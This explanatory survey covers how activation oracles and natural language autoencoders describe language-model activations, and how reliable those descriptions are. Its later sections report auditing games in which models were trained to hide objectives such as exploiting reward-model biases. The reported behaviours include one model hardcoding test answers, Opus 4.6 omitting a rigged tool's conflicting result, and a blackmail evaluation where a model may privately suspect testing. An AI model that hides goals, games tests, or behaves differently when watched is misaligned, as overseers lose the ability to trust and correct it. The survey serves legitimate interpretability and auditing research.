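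In many other tests, an oracle can succeed through text inversion, which means recovering the nearby text from the activation and then answering from that text alone, as any reader could. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to this. It also reports that oracles' answers were often too vague to be shown wrong, and that when researchers pushed for specifics, the oracles confidently made them up.

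### Asking about what the model writes next

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) attributes part of this problem to the training questions. Many LatentQA questions are about details of a complicated prompt that an activation may not contain. An oracle trained on them can improve only by recovering the prompt's text or guessing.

The new questions come from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, splits this reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part, such as whether the original model is about to abandon its current approach. The oracle gets activations only from the first part. The question should be hard to answer from the first part's words but plausibly answerable from its activations. The correct answer comes from the second part, which brings the training closer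 to what the original model was working on.

Replacing only the LatentQA questions raised the average score on the researchers' set of tests from 0.244 to 0.310, on a scale adjusted for chance. The score rose to 0.435 after further changes, which included using activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, training on text that the model had written itself, and inserting the activations more strongly.

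Giving the oracle more activations also helps. On a task about why a model was about to change its line of reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the activations of the last 50 tokens. The same language model scored lower than 2.10 when it answered from the full text.

Bauer and colleagues also found a simple way to filter out guesses. On a test in which the oracle must name a secret word that a model avoids saying, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers took ten answers for each case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the answers were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained.

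Bauer and colleagues make modest claims about the gains in capability. Oracles they trained on narrow tasks matched but never clearly beat linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of an activation's numbers. In one early run, a model trained in the same way but given the preceding text instead of activations did about as well as the oracle. The researchers don't consider this strong evidence. If the result held on all tasks, an oracle could still show whether a particular activation contains some piece of information, but it would be no better for monitoring than a trained model that reads the text.

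### A round trip through words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that doesn't require known correct descriptions. The idea is that if a description captures most of what is in an activation, which is a list of numbers, another model should be able to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers can't check the description directly, so they compare the rebuilt activation with the original.

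An NLA makes this round trip in three steps:

1. The target model, which stays unchanged, reads some text, and the researchers record the activation h at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbalizer, a copy of the target model, receives a fixed prompt with h in place of one token. It writes a description of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, another copy that stops at the chosen layer, reads only the description and produces a rebuilt activation ĥ.

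The reconstructor's own activation at that layer reflects having read a prompt that contains a description. Šekrst and Geld point out that this isn't the state the researchers want. The reconstructor therefore also needs a learned transformation, which multiplies its activation by a matrix and adds a constant to estimate the original activation.

Neither copy works at the start. The verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word. So the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by a third model, Claude Opus 4.5. They cut texts off at random points and ask Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there in order to predict the next words. For a text cut off at "Annals of the Jos", the summary noted, among other things, that the name of the Joseon dynasty needed completing. The verbalizer learns to produce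 the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

Opus 4.5 is given the text but not the activation, so its summary is a guess that can leave out things the activation contains or include things it doesn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The summaries' style of short paragraphs with topic headings also persists through the rest of the training.

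### Rewarding the verbalizer for a good rebuild

In the second stage, the researchers train the two halves together, without summaries. The aim is to make the loss L, the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations, as small as possible:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by direct correction, since the researchers know exactly which numbers it should have produced. Nobody knows which words the verbalizer should have written, so it learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a model's better-rewarded attempts more likely. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each description earns a higher reward the closer the activation rebuilt from it is to the original. If four descriptions lead to squared errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the first more likely and the last less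 likely, and has little effect on the two that match the average.

A raw error is hard to interpret, because activations may vary a lot or a little. The researchers therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so the bottom of the fraction is the error from guessing the average every time. With an average squared error of 0.25 and a variance of 1, the FVE is 1 − 0.25/1 = 0.75. With the same error and a variance of 0.5, it would be 0.5. Because the errors are squared, an FVE of 0.75 means the typical distance between the original and rebuilt activations is still half of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average.

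Training on the summaries typically gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and the joint training raises it to 0.6–0.8. The FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain takes several times as many steps as the one before. For Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, the rise from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. According to *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an NLA trained for one model still works on lightly retrained versions of it, with little loss in FVE, so researchers don't always have to repeat the training for each new version.

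### The same idea, independently

Chalnev (2026) independently arrived at nearly the same method in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. He reasoned that a text translated into another language and back should roughly match the original, and that the same test could apply to activations and English. He trained a pair of models on activations from the middle layer of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The training began with LatentQA questions and token prediction, followed by 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate reconstruction of the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit his work and an unpublished 2023 proposal for a similar design by Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt.

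Chalnev is more sceptical of the results. His descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but he takes this mostly as confirmation that the round trip works, not that the descriptions are good. When the text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, one description had the right structure but said Sarah was giving away marbles.

He also compared the descriptions with linear probes. A probe on the last token's activation identified a text's sentiment 88.5% of the time, while GPT-5 identified it 72.5% of the time from the description. On two-digit arithmetic, the description never contained the right answer. A probe on the same activations always got the first digit right, so the descriptions left out information that the activations contained.

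Chalnev's models were much smaller than Anthropic's largest, and his descriptions ran to 128 tokens, compared with up to about 500 for the NLA. Some of these failures may therefore not occur in the NLA, but his explanation of them probably still applies because the reward is essentially the same.

### Why is the text readable at all?

The loss has no term for readable English or for truth. It rewards a description whenever the reconstructor's output is close to the original activation. The verbalizer and reconstructor could achieve this in at least two ways without describing the activation. The verbalizer could copy the text that the target model had read, and the reconstructor could then process that text as the target model did. Or, because the two are trained together, they could develop a private code.

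NLA descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences from the original text. The verbalizer can't copy everything, though, because the descriptions are shorter than most of the texts in training.

Two things discourage the verbalizer from developing a private code. It already writes ordinary English after the first stage of training, and a penalty then discourages its word choice from drifting too far from a reference model's. The first stage seems to matter a great deal. In some early runs without it, the text became garbled even as the reconstruction score (FVE) kept rising.

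Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by rewriting finished descriptions and measuring how much worse the reconstructor did. They paraphrased the text, shuffled its bullet points and translated it into French. These changes should have destroyed any information hidden in the exact wording or order. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow as training went on.

This is good evidence against codes that depend on the form of the explanation, but weaker evidence against codes in its content. If the verbalizer had learned to mention a king whenever the activation came from a legal document, the French version would still mention a king, and the reconstructor could still use it. But a human reader would wrongly think the document was about a king.

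In another rewrite, the researchers removed contradictory claims to make a description coherent, and the FVE fell substantially. They note that this rewrite removes information, so the fall isn't clear evidence of a code, and the contradictory claims may just be alternative guesses about the same text. But the contradictory claims apparently helped the reconstructor, even though they can't all be true. A description can therefore help rebuild an activation while including claims a reader shouldn't believe, and NLA descriptions do contain many false details.

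Descriptions can become less useful even as reconstruction improves. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and ran several tests during training. Results on every test improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing which mathematical technique the model might be using and which period a book came from. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that helped the reconstructor little were replaced by details that helped it more.

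The researchers also tried rewarding truth, using a language model to judge whether each checkable claim fitted the text. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, presumably because a vague claim is harder to fault. When they did it only for a final 50 steps, the checkable claims became considerably more accurate, and results on the other tests suffered little, except on one involving concepts that the researchers had artificially inserted. The judge can check only claims about the text, so there is still no way to mark claims about what the model is doing with the text as right or wrong.

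### Editing the words to change the behaviour

The reconstructor turns text into activations, so researchers can also use it to change a model's activations. They edit a description, reconstruct an activation from each version, and add the difference to the activation in the running model. If the model's behaviour changes to match the edit, that is some evidence that the model uses what the description refers to, as when researchers swapped the Texas feature for California.

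Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6, which they asked to complete a rhyming couplet. Its first line ended with "grab it", and the model normally ended the second with "rabbit". The NLA's description at the line break, before the second line began, already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". With Δ as the difference between the two rebuilt activations, they changed the activation h at the line break to

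h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the push. At sufficient strength, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. One completion was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the other completions were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

The result shows that the direction from the rabbit text to the mouse text has a meaningful effect on the model, and that a change at the line break can alter a rhyme several words later. It is weaker evidence that the verbalizer read a plan from the activation, because the researchers could have written both texts without the verbalizer and the reconstructor would still have turned them into a direction. It also does not show that the rest of the description was accurate, which quoted a line, absent from the prompt, about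 wearing a white jacket.

Adding a difference is also a lenient test, because any error common to both rebuilt activations cancels out. In a stricter version, the researchers replaced the original activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This didn't change the rhyme on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The test may therefore have failed on Opus 4.6 partly because the researchers chose the wrong layer.

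Another worry is that the mouse edit made the word "mouse" more likely with no plan involved. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. The researchers then edited the descriptions to say that even numbers earned a penalty, and pushed the activation at a single token of the prompt in the corresponding direction. The model gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than from a push in a random direction.

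The word "penalty" doesn't itself make odd numbers more likely, so the edit seems to have changed something the model uses to choose its answer. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers note that it doesn't seem to occur when people use Opus 4.6 through Anthropic's public interface.

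## How much of what these sentences say is true?

Descriptions of activations mix true claims with false ones, and the false ones are often close to the truth. Given a text about the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, an NLA may produce a description that gets the topic right but includes a false claim that the text mentions a particular Joseon king.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often the claims in descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations were true. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, picked out the claims that the original text could confirm or refute and judged each one. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. Zhang and Turner (2026) give the rates as 64% for themes, 28% for named things such as people, and 24% for details such as quotations in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* Most of the false claims were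 still related to the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that a claim is true, such as repetition. They ran the NLA on each of the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions contained each claim from the final one. True claims recurred more often than false ones, presumably because a detail invented at one token is less likely to reappear at the next.

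Another possible sign that a claim is true is how much the reconstructor relies on it. The researchers deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the rebuilt activation became. On average, it worsened more when they deleted a true claim than a false one, and more when they deleted a false claim related to the text than an unrelated one. But the results for individual texts were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim. The researchers advise people to read the descriptions for themes, give more weight to claims that recur, and compare claims with the text where possible.

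### Mostly unsupported, and still useful

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, a September 2026 paper by Lek and colleagues, measures usefulness and truth separately. It uses three judges, which are all the same language model given different material:

- The utility judge gets a description and a multiple-choice question, but not the original text.
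- The source-support judge gets the description and the text. It splits the description into claims and marks each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
- The writing judge gets only the description and counts defects such as unfinished sentences, contradictions and repetition.

Lek and colleagues applied these tests to the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The utility judge correctly answered 79–86% of classification questions about properties such as a text's topic, sentiment or tense. It also picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. But the text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims in the same descriptions.

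One of the paper's examples shows how both results are possible. The text explained that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was giving someone's real name, but it included invented names such as Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell. Each invented name counts as a false claim, but a reader could still correctly answer that the text names a person, because one correct claim about the topic is enough to answer a question about it.

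The classification questions have between 2 and 14 possible answers, so a reader with no description would get a fair number right by guessing. A model that could read the original text would probably do well on all these tasks, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say of their own similar tests. A separate benchmark, CHIVE, tests whether a description tells such a model anything new. An "unsupported" claim is not always false, since it may be true but go beyond the text.

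The descriptions contain more than a general topic. In a harder test, the judge answered questions that have different answers for two similar texts. For example, the texts might be "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and the question might be who lent the book. With no description, the judge could only guess between two answers. With the right description, the probability it gave to the correct answer was typically 60–67% before reinforcement learning and 68–82% late in training (converted from the paper's average log-probabilities).

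Lek and colleagues' main measure of utility shows a larger gain because it compares the right description with a wrong one, the description of the other text in the pair. Most of that gain came from the wrong description becoming more misleading.

### Does training make the descriptions less true?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, though they might have expected it to fall because true claims help reconstruction more. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and report that confabulation rises as reconstruction improves. Zhang and Turner also found that descriptions became less true.

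| | Models described | What the judge measured | Change during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Three Claude models | False claims about the text | Roughly flat |
| Lek and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Apertus-v1.5-8B | Claims the text contradicts or doesn't support | Up by as much as 11 points |
| Zhang and Turner | Qwen2.5-7B | Truth of each claim from 0 to 1, with partial credit | True share down from 21% to 7.6% |

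Part of the disagreement comes from how Lek and colleagues present their result. They report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between FVE and a "confabulation index", which also includes bad writing:

I = ½ × (R / R₀ + D / D₀)

R is the share of claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support, D is the number of writing defects per description, and R₀ and D₀ are their values before reinforcement learning. If R stayed at 75% while D doubled from 0.7 to 1.4, the index would rise from 1 to 1.5 without any increase in false claims.

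Most of the measured rise seems to come from the writing. The paper's other figures imply that R grew by at most about a sixth, while D grew by roughly three quarters or more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that writing quality declined steadily, so the same index would probably have risen for the Claude models too.

The results still differ. On the small open models, the share of claims that don't hold up rose by around 11 to 13 points in the worst cases, while on the Claude models it barely changed. It's hard to say why, because the studies used different judges, and different models wrote the summaries for the first stage of training. Model size may matter, and so may the mix of claims. At the accuracy rates for Opus 4.6, a description that is half themes and half details would be 44% true, and one that is a quarter themes and three quarters details would be 34% true. So if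 training makes descriptions more specific, they can become less true overall even though each kind of claim is as accurate as before.

### Starting from false summaries

Zhang and Turner asked Claude to write false summaries to test how much an NLA's final descriptions depend on the summaries used in the first stage of training. For a text about Latin American textile art, for instance, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

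The false summaries made a large difference at first. After the first stage of training, the FVE was 0.33, compared with 0.61 for an NLA trained on ordinary summaries. But after reinforcement learning, the two NLAs reached 0.68 and 0.70. Their descriptions were not equally true. Only 0.7% of the claims from the NLA with the false start fitted the text, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary one. (Zhang and Turner call such claims "plausible", but they mean true of the text, not convincing.)

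An NLA can reconstruct activations nearly as well with about a tenth as many true claims. Zhang and Turner suggest two reasons. The true claims that remain may be the ones that matter most for reconstruction. Claude nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly, even when told to make everything up. An NLA trained only on the last paragraph of the ordinary summaries, which is about the final token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also follow a pattern. If Claude invents different things for recipes and for legal documents, the reconstructor can learn which inventions go with which kind of text.

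Another of their experiments is more encouraging. They added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, and the verbalizer learned to repeat it. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 of the 780 steps. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the summaries, mentions of the city fell to 9% of descriptions within 100 steps and to 0.2% by the end. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, so words that didn't help reconstruction left less room for others.

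The experiments, which used one small, fairly old model and a small training set, suggest that training keeps claims that help the reconstructor and removes those that don't, whether or not the claims are true. The Opus 4.6 NLA had far more true claims than either of Zhang and Turner's NLAs, although its FVE was lower, at 0.61.

### A true description that earns nothing

The reward can also miss true information. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation made of two numbers, which is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). If it points right, the description "horizontal" is true and rules out half of the possibilities.

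The reconstructor must output an arrow of length 1. If it outputs "right", its squared error is 0 when the activation points right and 4 when it points left, which averages 2. If it outputs "up", the error is 2 in both cases. Every other output also averages 2. The lowest average error possible without a description is also 2, so the description "horizontal" doesn't increase the average reward.

In general, the lowest possible average error is

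2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Right and left average to zero, as do all four directions together. A description that narrows down the possibilities without changing their average therefore can't improve the best reward.

Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description. Suppose noise has moved the arrow from (1, 0) to (0.55, 0.5), and the typical noise in each number is 0.6. Without a description, the original activation is about 51% likely to point right and 44% likely to point up. The best estimate is a compromise, (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. With the description "horizontal", the probability of right rises to 96% and the best estimate becomes (0.91, 0). The error falls to 0.008, so the description now earns a reward.

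The full method does this across a range of noise levels. The reconstructor estimates the noise ε, which is equivalent to estimating the activation, since the noisy copy is a known mixture of the two. The verbalizer's reward is

R = −½ ∫ (average of ‖ε − ε̂‖²) dλ

where ε̂ is the estimated noise and λ runs from −8, where the copy is almost all noise, to 8, where it is almost clean. Most of the useful signal comes from the middle of this range. With very little noise, the reconstructor can see the activation without needing the description. With nothing but noise, the problem of opposite directions returns. In the four-direction example, "horizontal" earns about 0.69 more than an uninformative description. That is the natural logarithm of 2, the amount of information gained by halving the possibilities.

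Lek and colleagues compared Flow-NLA with standard NLAs that they had trained on the same models:

| Model and method | Classification questions right | Claims contradicted or unsupported | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B, standard | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
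| Apertus-v1.5-8B, standard | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful for classification, and their claims were better supported, but most of the claims still failed the check. On two of the three models, the descriptions were slightly worse for predicting whether the model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification.

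The four-direction example explains how Flow-NLA can reward more information. It doesn't explain why the claims became better supported, because the new reward, like the old one, doesn't check them against the text. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still reward unsupported wording. The new reward may also not account for all of the improvement, because the training methods differed in other ways. For instance, Flow-NLA scored descriptions with a running average of recent reconstructors instead of the latest one.

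### Can the reconstructor detect one false claim?

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) argues that an NLA's descriptions will identify the right activation but won't help anyone tell a true account of it from a similar false one, because training rewards only identifying the activation.

Denamganaï tested this on one released NLA, using its reconstructor in place of a human reader. The true account scored higher than accounts of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than fluent accounts with a single false claim only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With only 35 such cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is about one and a half standard errors above chance, so the reconstructor may not have been able to detect the false claim at all.

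The paper is a single-author draft from October 2026. Its test uses the NLA's own description as the "true" account. That description probably contains false claims already, so the test measures whether the reconstructor detects one more. The reconstructor has an advantage over a human reader because the test compares its output with the real activation, which a person can't interpret. But a person can read the conversation and reject a claim that contradicts it.

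*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found something similar with many more claims. The study took 1,517 specific claims from descriptions by the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and changed each to a false alternative. Only about 2% of the changes made reconstruction noticeably worse (1.6% to 4.2%, depending on the threshold). This is a lower bound, because the test misses a lot. In a related check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

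Dingeto's result is compatible with the finding that deleting true claims harms reconstruction. Deleting "the text mentions King Jungjong" deprives the reconstructor of a clue that the text is about Korean history, whereas replacing Jungjong with another Joseon king preserves that clue. Dingeto also found that paraphrasing descriptions did little harm while masking their content words ruined the reconstruction, which suggests that the general meaning mattered much more than the specific facts.

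Dingeto found private codes in small artificial models, of the kind that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for in their NLAs. The models read stories built from templates, so every fact in the stories was known. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer learned to use some false wording that the reconstructor relied on. For the affected facts, changing the wording harmed reconstruction 53–89% of the time with the original reconstructor, but only 8–23% of the time with one trained separately. True claims kept their effect on reconstruction with both.

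Denamganaï had another model reword descriptions and found almost no loss. This result, like the rewrites by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, is evidence against codes in the exact wording but not against codes in the content, such as those in Dingeto's models. Reading the descriptions with a separately trained reconstructor is a better test for codes in the content.

Dingeto proposes to fix this by changing the model that the NLA describes. During training, simple classifiers attached to the model push it to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. On Pythia-160M, a small open model, this raised the share of words attributed to the text that were true from 6% to 44%. A separate linear probe was a better guide than the descriptions. Given a random true claim and a random false one, it ranked the true one higher about 96% of the time.

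The remedy requires training the model and works only for facts that developers choose in advance. But the experiments give a reason to prefer a probe to the reconstruction score. When Dingeto replaced a true word with whichever false one kept the score highest, the usual penalty for a false word shrank by about 87%. The probe still detected most of these falsehoods, because it reads the activation, which doesn't change when the description is edited.

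### Whose knowledge is in the description?

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether descriptions reflect information from the described model or from the verbalizer. The tests covered Patchscopes and verbalizers trained on LatentQA's questions, but did not cover NLAs.

Earlier evaluations used factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. On these questions, a Llama model that saw only the text and the question got 64% right, the same as the trained verbalizer, which saw activations instead of the text. Patchscopes got 38%. A correct answer on such a test is therefore poor evidence that a description reveals anything about the model beyond the text it has read.

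The researchers then trained the described model on biographies of invented people. In one version, each person had the country and tastes their name would suggest, and the trained verbalizer identified the country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled these facts among the people, its score fell to 3%. When they also made up the names and facts, it scored 0 on every question. Given activations from the shuffled version, verbalizers produced answers that matched the original facts better than the shuffled facts the described model had learned, apparently because they guessed from the name.

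The reverse test gave the verbalizer knowledge that the described model lacked. A faithful description should contain none of these facts, but the trained verbalizer answered 12–45% of the questions correctly, depending on the subject. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Even those guesses were invented answers that the described model had never encountered.

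Verbalizers sometimes do better than this. In the similar test by Karvonen and colleagues, activation oracles recovered a few of the facts that only the described model had learned. An NLA's verbalizer also starts as a copy of the model it describes, so the two have learned mostly the same facts. But a model isn't always using a fact it has learned. If an activation encodes "Joseon dynasty" and "1519", the verbalizer could supply the king's name from its training, and the description would look the same as if the activation had encoded the name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could in principle infer things that the activation doesn't encode.

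### Claims about what the model is thinking

All of these checks on NLA descriptions concern the input text. Li and colleagues could test claims about a model's knowledge only because they had put that knowledge in the model. Lek and colleagues instructed their source-support judge to leave out claims about hidden computation, since those can't be checked against the text.

Denamganaï distinguishes claims about the conversation, claims about what an activation contains, and claims about the model's whole process, such as what it plans. Only claims about the conversation can be checked directly, but people mostly want an NLA for the other two kinds, because they can already read the conversation.

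Error rates for claims about the text may not apply to claims about the model's thinking. Suppose a model mistakes a user for a doctor. A description that calls the user a doctor would fail the check against the text, even though it accurately reports the model's mistake. The check could also miss errors. A false claim that the model plans to refuse a request would count as neither supported nor contradicted by the text, so it wouldn't appear in the error rate.

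It is also harder to tell which claims are reliable here. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that repeated claims about the text are more likely to be true, but a verbalizer with a consistent bias would repeat the same false claim across many tokens. Zhang and Turner's Carthage experiments are somewhat reassuring, since training removed a claim that appeared regardless of the activation. But training could keep a false claim that helps the reconstructor. For example, a verbalizer might claim that the model suspects a test whenever the text looks like an exam, which would help the reconstructor identify exam-like texts even if the model suspected nothing.

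## Do descriptions of internal states help predict or diagnose a model's behaviour?

Nobody can directly check claims about a model's thinking, but researchers can test whether descriptions of its activations help an investigator do better on a task with a known answer. Such descriptions have helped AI agents uncover a motive that researchers had hidden in a model, and have helped people trace odd behaviour to its source. In a large test on ordinary behaviour, however, they didn't improve predictions.

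### Finding a hidden behaviour

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to behave in an unwanted way and hide it, and an investigator tries to identify the behaviour. The researchers can score the result because they chose the behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the hidden objective in one early game. People can't play the same game twice, so later games use AI agents as investigators. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, for example, an agent used interpretability tools to hypothesise that a model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model.

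Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an NLA to an agent of this kind and had it investigate the model from the early game, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden goal was to get high scores from its reward model (the system that scores a model's answers during training). The model had first learned from documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which supposedly listed 52 biases that all reward models share, such as a bias for recipes with chocolate and a bias against advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases without revealing why.

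To win, the agent had to show that the model had learned that its habits were documented biases of reward models. Finding a habit, such as putting chocolate in an omelette, wasn't enough. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the researchers varied which tools it had.

Agents with an NLA could identify the root cause without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably done. When agents had access to all the training data, those with an NLA won more often than those without one. Sparse autoencoders made no reliable difference in either case. They revealed individual biases, such as the one about chocolate, but not the idea of reward-model bias that connects them.

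The NLA didn't help when the agent could search only the first-stage data, which contained the Oxford documents, because the agent found them almost immediately by searching for "reward model". When it could search all the data, the agent did worse, because it mostly searched the later stages of training, where it expected the problem to be.

In a typical successful run without access to the training data, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's internal states across the reply, and found one that described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. In a separate check, some descriptions mentioned the Oxford study even when the prompt was a general question about the model's hidden goal.

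The NLA's training text didn't include the Oxford documents, but the verbalizer is a copy of the audited model and had already learned about them, so it may have supplied some of this information itself. That would be a flaw in a description of the model's internal state at one moment. It matters less to an auditor, because the audited model had learned the same thing and the lead was correct.

Two choices probably made the game easier. The NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to pick. The researchers also extended the scoring rules to credit evidence from inside the model, because they thought the old rules undervalued it. This change may be fair, but it favours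 tools that read activations.

### Fifty-six models with secrets

Sheshadri and colleagues made a broader comparison using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests or scepticism about AI regulation. Half of the models learned the behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations. All of them then received either weaker or stronger training not to confess it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right.

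The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which had no access to activations, raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a second model writes many different openings, and the audited model continues them as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant.

Tools that read or alter activations helped less, and only on some models. Across five such tools, the average win rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, it fell by about 4 points. Activation oracles were among the better of the five, while sparse autoencoders helped little. The comparison didn't include NLAs.

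Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With chat alone, the agent identified one model's scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with labelled sparse autoencoder features and in 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that only generate varied inputs for the model.

No tool that reads activations helped the agent detect that one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The agent caught this behaviour by having the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies. This worked in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

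Agents also failed to use good evidence. One model responds to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder's labels pointed to programming contests and their input formats, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A low win rate can therefore result from poor descriptions or from an agent using them poorly.

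### Real faults in Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also used NLAs to investigate problems that nobody had deliberately introduced. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. In one conversation, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The descriptions referred to Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

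The researchers then counted mentions of languages in the descriptions of five such conversations, each involving a different language. The descriptions often mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the reply began, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in their original language. They later found such data, which strongly supports their explanation, but only retraining without the faulty data would show directly that it caused the behaviour.

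A second case looked like dishonesty. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's different result. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before using the tool. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

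An attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output, supports the account of where 491 came from. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it contributed more to the output than a feature for numbers ending in 92 from the tool's result. The conclusion about deception has less support, because it rests mainly on where the descriptions mentioned deception.

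### Unspoken suspicion of a test

A safety test is less informative if the model knows it is being tested, because the model may then behave better than in real use. Researchers usually detect such suspicion when a model mentions it, but a model could suspect a test without saying so.

One of Anthropic's tests measures whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him, and it never mentioned a test in its reasoning. But one NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

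Because nobody can observe what the model believed, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the situation in three ways that should make the model more or less suspicious, and checked whether the descriptions changed to match. For each transcript, they ran the NLA on 50 random tokens of the model's reply. They counted the transcript as suspicious if a grading model found a reference to a test in any of the 50 descriptions.

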